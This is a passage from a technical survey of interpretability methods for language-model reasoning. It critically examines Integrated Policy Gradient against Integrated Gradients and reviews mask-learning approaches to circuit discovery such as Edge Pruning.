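Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. The average of ∂log π/∂h over rollouts is the sum of π · ∂log π/∂h, which equals the sum of ∂π/∂h. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is 0, and multiplying it by a constant still gives 0.

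At the start of the path in the one-token example, a baseline of 0.5 removes the noise completely. A rewarded token gives 0.5 × 1 and the other gives −0.5 × −1, so every sample's estimate is exactly 0.5. At the end of the path, however, subtracting the average reward raises the standard deviation for a from 0.02 to 0.38, because the model fails only 5% of the time there and almost the whole estimate then comes from those failures.

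*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that, leaving aside an average over the rollout's length, the gradient with respect to the sampled token's logit is proportional to the advantage times 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. Most of the signal therefore comes from points where the model could easily have written something else. A token with probability 0.99 contributes 0.01 times the advantage, while one with probability 0.2 contributes 0.8 times the advantage.

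Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training models on mathematics, gets its baseline from a group of rollouts for the same prompt. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts out of five are right, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.5, and the wrong one gets −2. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient.

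*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the gradient larger on questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the expected gradient in large groups is that of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. This multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and 4.6 for one it gets right 95% of the time.

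Normalisation can change which unit ranks first. Suppose one unit raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on a question the model gets right half the time, and another raises it by 5 points on a question the model gets right 95% of the time. The first unit adds more correct answers, but after normalisation in large groups, the scores are roughly 0.20 and 0.23, so the second unit ranks higher.

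### Extending EAP-IG to chains of thought

The same identity could extend EAP-IG, the version of IG that scores edges. One proposal, which its author had not implemented, gives each edge a dial z that blends its clean and corrupted values:

edge value = z · clean value + (1 − z) · corrupted value

When an edge's dial z is at 1, the edge is intact, and when it is at 0, the edge carries only what it would on the corrupted input. All the dials move together from 0 to 1. At several points along this path, the partly corrupted model generates a batch of rollouts, and the score-function identity gives the slope of the expected loss with respect to each dial. Each edge's score is the average of its slopes over the path. Using separate dials for each time step could also show when an edge matters.

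Because each batch comes from the partly corrupted model, the scores would add up to the difference in expected loss between the two ends of the path. However, fast software for generating long texts can't easily run a blend of clean and corrupted activations. The method also needs a corrupted counterpart for every token the model writes. Swapping "John" for "Mary" in a fixed sentence is easy, but a line of algebra that the model has just written has no obvious counterpart.

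The proposed formula is also incomplete for some losses. It lets the loss compare the outputs of the partly corrupted model with those of the original, so turning a dial changes the loss even when the text stays the same. The identity assumed that the reward for a given text is fixed. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) deals with this situation in training, where one model both writes the reasoning and determines the reward, by adding a second term:

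∂J/∂h = E[R · ∂log π/∂h + ∂R/∂h]

Leaving out the second term can cause a large error. If the reward for the right token in the one-token example were p, the model's probability for that token, instead of 1, the expected reward would be p², with a slope of 2p · ∂p/∂a. The first term alone gives half of that slope. A loss that depends only on an outside checker's mark doesn't need the second term.

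The main objection to the proposal is that long chains of reasoning may be too chaotic for gradients at a few points to predict the effect of ablating an edge, since one different token early on can change the rest of the text. The proposer replied that if the process is truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the expected outcome at all. Alternatively, the units' real effects may be fairly regular and only the gradient estimates chaotic, in which case ablating a unit and generating many new rollouts might work better. The proposer added that policy gradients had proved much less chaotic than pathwise gradients in earlier work on continuous systems.

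The concession in the first reply is too large. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, however erratic the reasoning that led to it. Comparing 100 rollouts with a unit ablated and 100 with it intact therefore gives the unit's effect with a standard error of at most about 0.07, whether the rollouts have ten tokens or 10,000. But each unit needs its own ablated batch, so testing a thousand units would take about 100,000 rollouts. Policy gradients score all the units from one batch, but the scores get noisier as rollouts get longer. The second reply is therefore better, and only an experiment can show how regular the effects are.

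### How Integrated Policy Gradient works

IPG carries out a related idea for units instead of edges. Its score for unit i on one problem is

IPG_i = Σ_t (h_t,i − h′_t,i) · (1/q) · Σ_k E[A · ∂log π(a_t | s_t; h′_t + (k/q)(h_t − h′_t)) / ∂h_t,i]

for k = 1 to q. Here h_t,i is the unit's value at step t, h′_t,i is its baseline value, and A is the advantage. Li and colleagues use ten path steps (q = 10) and a baseline of zero, so the formula multiplies the unit's value by its average policy gradient between zero and that value, then adds up the results over the whole rollout.

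The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of three or five rollouts for each problem in a small dataset, and a checker or a second model trained to judge answers gives each one a reward.
2. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages.
3. The program computes each unit's IPG score for each problem and adds up the scores over the dataset.
4. It selects the units with the highest totals.

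The scores keep their signs, so the selected units are those that appear to raise the reward. The researchers then multiply these units' values by a constant to strengthen or weaken them. They report that strengthening the units improves accuracy on mathematics problems. By that measure, the estimates were unreliable with ten problems or fewer and became steadier from about 20.

The reward can be anything a program can compute from the text. Li and colleagues looked for units that control how long the model reasons by replacing the correctness reward with a function of the number of tokens. This flexibility is the main advantage over IG on a frozen rollout, which cannot use such a reward.

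The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single number in the residual stream, not one of the MLP neurons that gave such small circuits for verb agreement. The smaller of its two main test models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has 1,536 of these numbers per layer. A second version of IPG scores the 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder, of which 32 are active at a time. When the researchers change a feature, they add back the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that the change affects only the chosen feature.

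Adding up the scores over time gives one number per unit, but a unit that helps at one stage and harms at another can end up near zero. The formula also counts a unit's effect only through the token sampled at the same step. This includes the token's later consequences, because the reward depends on the whole rollout, but it omits the unit's direct effect on later positions through attention. Backpropagating the log probability of the entire rollout would include that effect.

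A zero baseline is awkward in the residual stream, because layer normalisation cancels any change in the stream's overall size before it reaches the next block. Shrinking the stream changes the output only because later blocks add their own contributions, which become larger relative to the original stream. In a late layer, few blocks remain, so most of the change may happen very close to zero. Ten evenly spaced points, the lowest at a tenth of the full value, could miss much of it. Li and colleagues found that using the mean hidden state as the baseline made little difference to their results, so the choice of baseline may affect the size of the scores more than the selection of units.

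### Which model writes the rollouts

Li and colleagues justify IPG with a completeness proof like the one for IG. They define J(α) as the expected reward when the model runs with its hidden state set a fraction α of the way from the baseline to its actual value. The score-function identity gives the slope of J at each α, and integrating this slope from 0 to 1 shows that the scores of all the units add up to J(1) − J(0), the difference in expected reward between the original model and the baseline.

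In this proof, the rollouts at each α come from the interpolated model, but in the paper's formula for computing IPG, they come from the original model and only the log probabilities depend on α. The published algorithm likewise extracts hidden states once per problem and has no step for generating new rollouts at each α. The paper describes its formula as a sampling estimate of the quantity in the proof, but the two are equal only if the program draws new rollouts at every α.

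Without new rollouts, the scores add up to something else:

total = E[A · (log π(τ; h) − log π(τ; h′))], averaged over the original model's rollouts

This score measures how much replacing the baseline activations with the actual ones raises the probability of the model's good rollouts relative to its bad ones. That is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the change in accuracy.

In the one-token example, scores computed from raw rewards and samples from the original model are too high. Subtracting the average reward lowers them to the endpoint gradient.

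| Source of the samples | Reward used | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated model | raw or minus the mean | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0.453 |
| Original model | raw | 0.409 | 0.205 | 0.614 |
| Original model | minus the mean | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.136 |

The last row is no coincidence. The original model draws the rewarded token with probability 0.953, and its advantage is 0.047. It draws the other token with probability 0.047, and that token's advantage is −0.953. At a point on the path where the rewarded token has probability p, the slopes of the two log probabilities with respect to a are 2(1 − p) and −2p. The estimate is therefore

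0.953 × 0.047 × 2(1 − p) + 0.047 × 0.953 × 2p = 0.090

The p cancels, so the estimate is the same at every point on the path and averaging has no effect. The reward baseline can also now bias the estimate, because the proof that it doesn't requires the samples to come from the same probabilities that the program differentiates.

In a real network, the logits are not a linear function of the units, so averaging along the path still corrects for some of that nonlinearity. But it does not correct for the flattening of the success rate in a model that is already reliable, and that flattening is one reason to integrate the expected reward.

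Drawing new rollouts at each of the ten path steps would fix the mismatch, but for 20 problems and groups of five it would take 1,000 rollouts instead of 100. Reweighting the old rollouts avoids generating more in principle, but each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the interpolated model makes each of 2,000 tokens 1% less likely, the weight is about two in a billion, and a few unusual rollouts would dominate the average.

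The sampling settings create a second mismatch. The paper lists a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.8, which restricts each draw to the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least 0.8. The identity requires log probabilities from this altered distribution, but the formula uses the model's ordinary ones. At the end of the path in the one-token example, the model would draw the rewarded token every time. All samples in a group would then get the same reward, so both units would score 0.

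### What normalising the rewards costs

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also breaks completeness, because the scores no longer measure contributions to expected reward. In the one-token example, the total for very large groups would be 1.13 instead of 0.453, even with samples from the interpolated model.

But IPG's groups are small, which removes most of the distortion when the reward is 0 or 1. In a group of three that contains both right and wrong answers, either one or two are right. The standard deviation is √2/3 in both cases, so dividing by it rescales all the scores equally. Bay and Yearick's formula for finite groups gives an expected gradient of √2 times the slope of the success rate on every question, easy or hard. In groups of five, the multiplier varies only from 1.72 on questions the model answers correctly half the time to 2 on those it almost always or almost never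 answers correctly. In groups of three or five, the 5-point gain in the earlier example would not outrank the 10-point gain.

Another drawback of small groups is that many are unanimous and so provide no signal. A group of G rollouts with success rate p is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Three rollouts agree 25% of the time on an even-odds question and 86% of the time on one that the model gets right 95% of the time. A dataset of 20 such easy questions would yield about three groups with any signal on average. Even groups of eight are often unanimous. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

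Scores from a reward model avoid most of these ties, because two answers rarely get exactly the same score. But normalisation enlarges trivial differences. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 produce the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and 1.22) as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A problem whose rollouts were all about equally good can therefore influence the ranking as much as one whose rollouts ranged from useless to perfect.

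## Integrated Policy Gradient tested against Integrated Gradients

IPG's formula does not match its completeness proof, but it could still select the right units. Li and colleagues compared its selections with the results of real ablations, then tried switching the selected units off and amplifying them. In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, IPG's selections match the ablation results far better than IG's do. The two methods are much closer on amplification, where the difference seems to come mainly from the quantity each method had to explain.

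### Models, tasks and rival methods

Most of the experiments use the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some use a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its much larger R1 model, and one uses Qwen3-14B. The main tasks are GSM8K (1,319 school word problems), MATH-500, AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American competition) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each).

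The researchers intervened on the residual stream in the second half of each model, in layers 20 to 26 of the small Qwen model and 22 to 28 of Llama. One test varied the number of neurons from the top 10 to the top 60, and several worked examples used the top 5%, which is 77 of the 1,536 in a Qwen layer. In most tests the models always chose the most probable next token, so each accuracy figure comes from a single run.

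Most of the rival methods rely on correlations. One picks the most active neurons. Another, Reasoning Neuron, picks neurons whose activity goes with concepts such as addition, and a third picks sparse-autoencoder features that are active around words such as "wait" and "but". The control vector method finds a direction in the residual stream that separates worked solutions from strings of random letters, and pushes the model along it without selecting units. These methods should be fairly easy to beat, since a unit can be active during reasoning without contributing to it. IG, AttnLRP and Neuron Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to neurons, are stronger competitors, but Li and colleagues put the amplification results for all three in an appendix.

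### Agreement with real ablations

For the first test, the researchers needed a list of important neurons that did not come from an attribution method. They set groups of neurons to zero, had the model solve problems, and recorded how far its accuracy fell. The reference set was the roughly 5% of neurons linked to the largest falls. The table shows how much each method's selection overlapped with this set.

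| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| IPG | 0.305 | 0.246 |
| IG | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Random choice | 0.064 | 0.064 |

If the reference set and each selection contain 77 of a layer's 1,536 neurons, and overlap is the share they have in common, then on the first model IPG finds about 23 of the reference neurons, IG finds 7 and the random choice finds 5. Two random sets of this size would share about 4 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. IPG's overlap is therefore far too high to be due to chance, but IG's could easily be. On the second model, IG's overlap is about the same as the random choice's.

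The reference set shares two features with IPG that help explain the gap. It measures importance by whether the final answer is right, which IPG's reward is also meant to capture, and it replaces neurons with zero, which is IPG's baseline value. IG instead explained the log probability of the answer's tokens in a fixed rollout. Most of the reasoning is already written by the time the model gives its answer, so IG may well have found neurons that help to copy out a result rather than reach it.

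Using accuracy for the reference set is reasonable because the researchers wanted to explain accuracy. The test gives good evidence that IPG's scores are related to accuracy and that IG's scores for answer tokens have very little relation to it. The test doesn't show how IG would have done with a target based on accuracy.

An overlap of 0.305 also leaves out about 70% of the reference set. Some of the missing neurons may not matter, because ablating neurons in groups can make a neuron look important just because it shares a group with one that is. Such errors would lower the overlap for every method, and nobody knows what a perfect method would score.

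### Switching the selected units off

Ablating the units that IPG selected lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while ablating random features lowered it only to 59.8%. The gap between the two ablations is 155 of the 500 problems, which is too large to plausibly be noise. This is the strongest result in the paper after the overlap test.

This experiment tests necessity against a random control, so it doesn't show that the selected units are sufficient for mathematics. It also doesn't show that they are specific to reasoning, because a model that can no longer write coherent text would fail at mathematics too.

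One worked example suggests that the damage can be more selective. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and brings in $10.50 a year, less $3 for upkeep, and the question is how many years it takes before the owner starts earning money. The tree breaks even after 12 years, so the right answer is 13. The unmodified model answered 12. It answered 13 when the researchers amplified the neurons that IPG had picked out. When they suppressed those neurons, the model set up the wrong equation and answered 20, though its prose was still readable. But this is one example that the researchers chose.

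Some ablation results in an earlier version of the paper are hard to make sense of. The unmodified model scored 82.41% on GSM8K, and its accuracy after ablating the top neurons was as follows.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76.72% |
| 20 | 73.24% |
| 30 | 72.71% |
| 40 | 82.18% |
| 50 | 10.69% |
| 60 | 81.20% |

The top 60 neurons should include the top 50, so ablating ten more neurons apparently restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy after ablation made a similar jump, from 79.37% to 6.52%, when the researchers computed the scores from 20 problems instead of 10.

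Zeroing a few critical numbers in the residual stream may break the whole network, in which case accuracy would depend mostly on whether a selection included them. That would explain the sudden collapses but not the recovery at 60, unless the selections were not nested or the settings changed between runs. The latest version omits the ablation columns from both tables. All this makes a single ablation figure less reassuring, though it doesn't directly undermine the MATH-500 comparison.

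### What amplification can show

In their other main test, Li and colleagues multiply the selected units' values by a constant slightly above 1, such as 1.1, and check whether the model solves more problems. The test is attractive because improving a model is harder than breaking it. But it is a poor measure of importance, because a unit can be essential even if increasing its value doesn't improve the model.

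The one-token example used to explain policy gradients shows how large the difference can be. The rewarded token has a logit of 2a + b, and both units are at 1, so its probability is 0.953. Ablating a lowers the probability to 0.731, a loss of 22 percentage points. Multiplying a by 1.1 raises it to 0.961, a gain of less than one point.

For a small amplification, the change in expected reward is roughly the unit's gradient times the change in its value. With a multiplier of 1.1, that is a tenth of the I×G score for expected reward, measured at the unit's actual value. In theory, then, the best ranking for slight amplification uses the gradient at the actual value. Averaging gradients over a path to zero instead attributes the change in reward between zero and the actual value.

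Amplification can also raise accuracy in ways that have little to do with reasoning. When the researchers used a reward for length instead of correctness, they found neurons that control how much the distilled model writes. As they raised the multiplier from 0.5 to 2, the average GSM8K solution shrank from 2,777 tokens to 1,795, while accuracy rose from 73.16% to 78.92%. Shorter solutions are more likely to finish before any length limit, so a model can score higher simply by completing more of them.

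This is unlikely to explain the gains on the small Qwen model. In a transfer test from an earlier version of the paper, the model's solutions to GSM8K averaged 320 tokens before amplification and 322 after, far below the limit of 2,048.

### The gains from amplification

The gains from amplifying IPG's neurons look different in percentages and in problems solved.

| Model and task | Unmodified | Amplified | Extra problems solved |
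|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 82.41% | 84.60% | 29 of 1,319 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 63.00% | 65.80% | 14 of 500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 10.00% | 20.00% | 3 of 30 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 73.60% | 76.00% | 12 of 500 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 33.33% | 40.00% | 2 of 30 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 27.27% | 34.34% | 14 of 198 |

Doubling the score on AIME 2024 meant solving three more problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. The results on GSM8K and MATH-500 are stronger evidence. Sparse-autoencoder features improved the small Qwen model almost as much as neurons did, bringing it to 84.76% on GSM8K and 66.00% on MATH-500.

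The gains also carried over between datasets. In the earlier version's transfer test, neurons selected on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.00% to 65.00%, compared with 63.60% for both the control vector and the most active neurons. Neurons selected on MATH-500 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.41% to 83.78%, compared with 83.39% for the control vector. These results make it less likely that IPG had merely found neurons that suited particular test problems, although its lead over the control vector on GSM8K was only five problems.

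IPG doesn't beat the alternatives in every test. On GPQA with Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying the neurons IPG picked gave 27.27% accuracy, compared with 27.78% for random neurons. The difference is one question, and both scores are barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so this is best read as a tie, which is still a failure for a method meant to find the important neurons. On MATH-500 with the same model, amplifying IPG's neurons did worse than amplifying the most active ones, which take almost no computation to find.

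Another problem with the distilled model's results is that its scores are surprisingly low before any modification. Li and colleagues report 60.60% on MATH-500, 16.67% on AIME 2024 and 13.33% on AIME 2025. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives 84.9%, 28.7% and 22.3% for the same model. Much of the gap could come from the decoding method and from length limits, which matter because this model tends to write long solutions.

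In the earlier version, amplification raised the distilled model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.67% to 30.00%, about what the unmodified model averaged in the other evaluation. The intervention may have partly made up for test conditions that had lowered the model's score.

Li and colleagues also compared IPG with ReFT, a method that trains a small change to the model's internal representations. ReFT lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.41% to 62.47%, and Llama's from 85.89% to 77.94%. The researchers suggest that it overfitted its 1,000 training problems or optimised the wrong objective. Because ReFT did so much worse than leaving the model alone, we can learn little about how good IPG is by comparing the two.

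### Is it the target or the estimator?

A comparison between IPG and IG can mix up two choices, the target and the estimator. The target is the quantity that the scores explain, such as the log probability of an answer or the reward for a whole rollout. The estimator is the method used to compute the scores, such as taking a gradient at one point or an average along a path.

IPG and IG both average the gradients of log probabilities in fixed rollouts along a straight path. Their estimators are nearly the same, so comparing the two methods mostly means comparing their targets. IG's target covers the tokens of the answer, while IPG's covers every token in the rollout, weighted by how much better or worse than average that rollout was.

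IPG's reward came either from a right-or-wrong check or from an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The table combines amplification results for the small Qwen model from three of the paper's experiments, so settings such as the layer may differ between rows.

| Target | Estimator | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of answer tokens | path average (IG) | 64.40% | 29.29% |
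| Right or wrong | path average (IPG) | 64.20% | 26.77% |
| Reward model's score | path average (IPG) | 65.80% | 35.35% |
| Reward model's score | endpoint policy gradient | 64.60% | not reported |

With the right-or-wrong reward, IPG solved one problem fewer than IG on MATH-500 and five fewer on GPQA. It solved more than IG only with the reward model, by 7 problems on MATH-500 and 12 on GPQA. If the settings were comparable, sampling whole rollouts and marking the final answers did not by itself improve the selection, and the benefit came from using a second, larger model to score the reasoning.

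A less damaging explanation for the weak result with right-or-wrong rewards is that groups of three rollouts may be too small. At the small Qwen model's success rate on GSM8K, more than half of these groups would be all right or all wrong and so give no signal, a problem that a reward model mostly avoids. Larger groups might therefore close much of the gap between the two rewards, but they would require generating more text.

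In the overlap test, IG was close to random at finding the neurons whose removal lowered accuracy. Yet amplifying the neurons it chose helped about as much as amplifying those that IPG chose with the simpler reward. The most likely reason is that amplification and ablation measure different things, and that small gains from amplification are easy to get.

The last two rows of the table keep the target fixed and change the estimator. With neurons selected by averaging the gradient along the path, the model solved 6 more MATH-500 problems than with neurons selected by the endpoint gradient. With sparse-autoencoder features, averaging led to 8 more solved problems. On AIME 2024, it led to one more with either kind of unit. The differences all favour averaging, but they are small. If the two neuron selections gave different results on 36 MATH-500 problems, with averaging right on 21 and the endpoint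 gradient right on 15, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

One would expect a modest benefit, because IPG samples its rollouts from the original model, and in the one-token example, sampling this way meant that averaging had no effect.

The estimator also made little difference when Nikankin and colleagues scored the steps of written reasoning, where all three of their gradient measures beat a method based on tokens instead of activations. That result may not carry over to neurons.

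IG for internal units also comes in several versions, and Arora and colleagues point out that these don't necessarily satisfy the original axioms. A weak result for one version with one target doesn't show that all versions perform poorly.

A cleaner experiment would test each target with each estimator, using the same rollouts, layer, baseline value and number of units. It would include a plain gradient of the answer's log probability, which is missing from the table.

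### Sensitivity to the settings

IPG's gains from amplification depend little on the baseline value. On GSM8K, accuracy after amplification was 84.60% with a baseline of zero, 84.45% with the mean hidden state and 84.00% with random noise. The random noise result is awkward because Li and colleagues included it as a baseline that carries no information, yet it kept almost three quarters of the gain.

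Ablation separated the baselines much more clearly than amplification did. Accuracy fell to 10.69% with neurons chosen using the zero baseline and 21.15% using the mean, but only to 78.16% using noise. This also suggests that amplification is too lenient a test to distinguish good selections of neurons from bad ones, although the 10.69% also appears in the puzzling table of ablations above.

The researchers also repeated the amplification test with random sampling, generating 16 solutions per problem and estimating the chance that at least one of eight would be right. That chance rose from 93.83% to 94.77% on GSM8K, from 76.38% to 77.77% on MATH-500 and from 25.07% to 32.61% on AIME 2024. The gains are consistent and don't depend on a single run, which answers one objection to the main results. But they are small on GSM8K and MATH-500, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

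Such a small test can produce very different scores for the same model. In repeated runs on AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy ranged from 30% to 70%, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but slightly altering the activations can still change the course of a long solution.

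The figures also changed between versions of the IPG paper. The distilled model's score on MATH-500 without intervention fell from 61.40% to 60.60%, a difference of four problems. The small Qwen model's score on GPQA after amplification, with the reward model, rose from 33.33% to 35.35%, also four questions. Several differences between methods are no larger than that.

### How few units carry the effect

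Li and colleagues argue that the important units form a small, concentrated group, because most of the gain from amplifying units comes from the top-ranked ones. On GSM8K, amplifying the top 10 neurons solved 7 more problems, the top 20 solved 19 more, the top 50 solved 29 more and the top 60 solved 23 more. They also report substantial gains from amplifying just one sparse-autoencoder feature.

The graph supporting the claim about single features shows the maximum accuracy for each number of features. If "maximum" means the best result over several multipliers, the graph will tend to exaggerate the gain, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck.

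The researchers also tried to work out what individual units do. They amplified one unit at a time, collected the problems the model newly got right, and had GPT-5 mini assign each improvement to one of four abilities: understanding the question, planning, thoroughness or calculation. Amplifying feature 8053 mainly improved calculation, while neuron 940 affected both thoroughness and understanding. This fits the common finding that features are more specialised than neurons. But GPT-5 mini had to choose one of the four labels, so an improvement with another cause, such as a change in wording that happened to help, would still have been assigned to one of these abilities.

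Amplifying a few top-ranked units improved the model, but the other 1,500 or so units in the layer, and every other layer, were still active. None of these experiments tested whether the top-ranked units are sufficient on their own, so they don't show that IPG finds a small circuit, and its results can't be compared with the faithful circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement.

No independent replication of the IPG results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Li and colleagues say they will release their code once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until then, other researchers would have to rebuild the method from its description and choose where to sample the rollouts, because the formula and the proof differ on this point.

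## Methods that learn which units to keep

Gradient and policy-gradient methods score the units first, and researchers then test whether the top-ranked ones are sufficient for the behaviour. Mask learning optimizes for sufficiency directly. It runs the network with some units ablated, measures how well it still produces the behaviour, and uses gradient descent to adjust which units to keep.

### A keep-weight for every unit

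A mask gives each unit a weight m between 0 and 1, and the network runs with a blend in place of the unit's ordinary value:

value = m · clean value + (1 − m) · corrupted value

A weight of 1 leaves the unit intact and a weight of 0 ablates it. The clean value is whatever the unit computes on the clean input in the partly ablated network, so it reflects any ablations in earlier layers. The model's own parameters stay frozen, and training changes only the mask. The loss has two parts:

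loss = task loss + λ · number of units kept

The task loss could be the KL divergence from the full model's prediction, or the negative logit difference. The second part of the loss penalizes keeping units, because removing them would otherwise do little to lower the loss. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for each unit kept.

Mask learning can find the best two-unit circuit in a + b − ab + 0.4c, the earlier example in which IG ranks both duplicates, a and b, above c. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the output minus the penalty is 0.6 for a and b, 0.8 for all three units, and 1.0 for a and c. Gradient descent can find a and c because the gradient of this score with respect to b's mask weight is 1 − m_a − 0.2, which turns negative once a's mask weight, m_a, passes 0.8. If the weights of a and b started exactly equal, they would stay equal, but any small difference between them grows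 until one reaches zero.

### Making the count differentiable

The number of units kept is a poor target for gradient descent because it doesn't change as a weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1, then jumps when the weight reaches exactly 0. Penalising the sum of the weights avoids the jump but also pushes down the weights of units worth keeping.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, got round this problem while looking for parameters to remove during training. They made each weight random and penalised the expected number of non-zero weights, which varies smoothly. In the simplest version, a coin toss decides whether each weight is kept or ablated. REINFORCE could estimate the gradient through the toss, but Louizos and colleagues rejected it because of its high variance, which also makes policy-gradient scores noisy.

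Their alternative, the hard-concrete distribution, turns a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 into a weight:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a separate log α for each unit, and β is a constant of about 2/3. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If log α is 0, then u = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, u = 0.7 gives 0.84 and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. With the same log α, the weight is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%.

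Both lines are ordinary formulas, so the gradient of the task loss passes through them to log α. The probability that a unit is not fully ablated also has a simple formula:

P(m > 0) = σ(log α + β · log 11)

This probability is 0.83 when log α is 0 and 0.20 when log α is −3. Summing it over all units gives the expected count that the loss penalises. At the end of training, the program rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

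### Pruning edges and neurons

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) gave every edge a hard-concrete weight. They set a target for the share of edges to remove, rather than a fixed λ, and training raised the penalty whenever the mask removed too few. The target rose from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tended to settle just below the target, so the researchers set some targets as high as 1.1, which would mean removing more edges than the model has. They also had to add masks for whole heads and blocks, because it was hard to reach small circuits with edge masks alone.

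The table compares circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of edges removed. Lower KL is better.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's lead is large, but EAP is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't include the stronger EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time. On simpler tasks, with one sentence template or only two possible answers, the gap between the three methods was smaller at moderate circuit sizes.

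The method also works on much larger models, but it needs a lot of computing power. In a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.9 million that evaluated Boolean expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs. Edge masks use a lot of memory because each part of the network needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping a running sum.

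*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) avoids that storage by masking the parts themselves. It trains masks for blocks, heads and individual neurons together, and removing a block removes everything inside it. This needs at most a third of the memory of earlier methods. On the indirect-object task, it removed half of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks and 76% of its heads, while Edge Pruning removed no MLP blocks and 43% of the heads. But the smaller circuit matched the model less well, with a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Counting heads and blocks is also a little unfair to Edge Pruning, because it tries to minimise edges.

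Mask learning is a form of training, so it may assemble a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. Selecting the right parts of even an untrained network can produce a subnetwork that performs a task. Haider and colleagues think this risk is greater when zeros or means replace the ablated values. They instead use corrupted values, which push the model towards a wrong answer.

Bhaskar and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits reflect the original mechanism. They deleted each circuit edge from the full model and, separately, from the circuit. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Deleting some edges affected the circuit slightly but not the model, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. The method also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

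A mask can still drop units that matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorted edges by whether they combine as OR, as AND or by simple addition, and found that Edge Pruning's circuits contained few OR or AND edges. A search for a small circuit should leave out redundant OR edges, but losing AND edges is an error. It can happen because training judges each edge separately. For the function ab, the gradient on a's mask weight is m_b − λ, where m_b is b's mask weight and λ is the penalty for keeping each input. If both mask weights fall below λ, training drives both to 0, even though keeping both inputs would be better for any λ below 0.5.

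### Sigmoid masks that cool

A simpler mask has no random draws. Each unit has a learned score s, and its weight is σ(s/T), where T is a temperature that falls during training. At first, all the weights are close to one half and can still move toward 0 or 1. As the temperature falls, they approach one or the other. For example, a unit with a score of 1 has a weight of 0.505 at a temperature of 50, 0.73 at 1 and 0.99995 at 0.1. Arora and colleagues used this mask as one of their two mask-learning baselines, lowering the temperature from 50 to 0.1 and penalizing the average weight. The other baseline used hard-concrete masks.

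Researchers adapt the method to what they want to find. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) fixes the number of heads, k, in advance, so it needs no penalty. The forward pass keeps only the k heads with the highest scores, and the backward pass computes gradients as if the mask were the smooth sigmoid. This straight-through estimator lets the model run with a true on-off mask, but the resulting gradient is biased.

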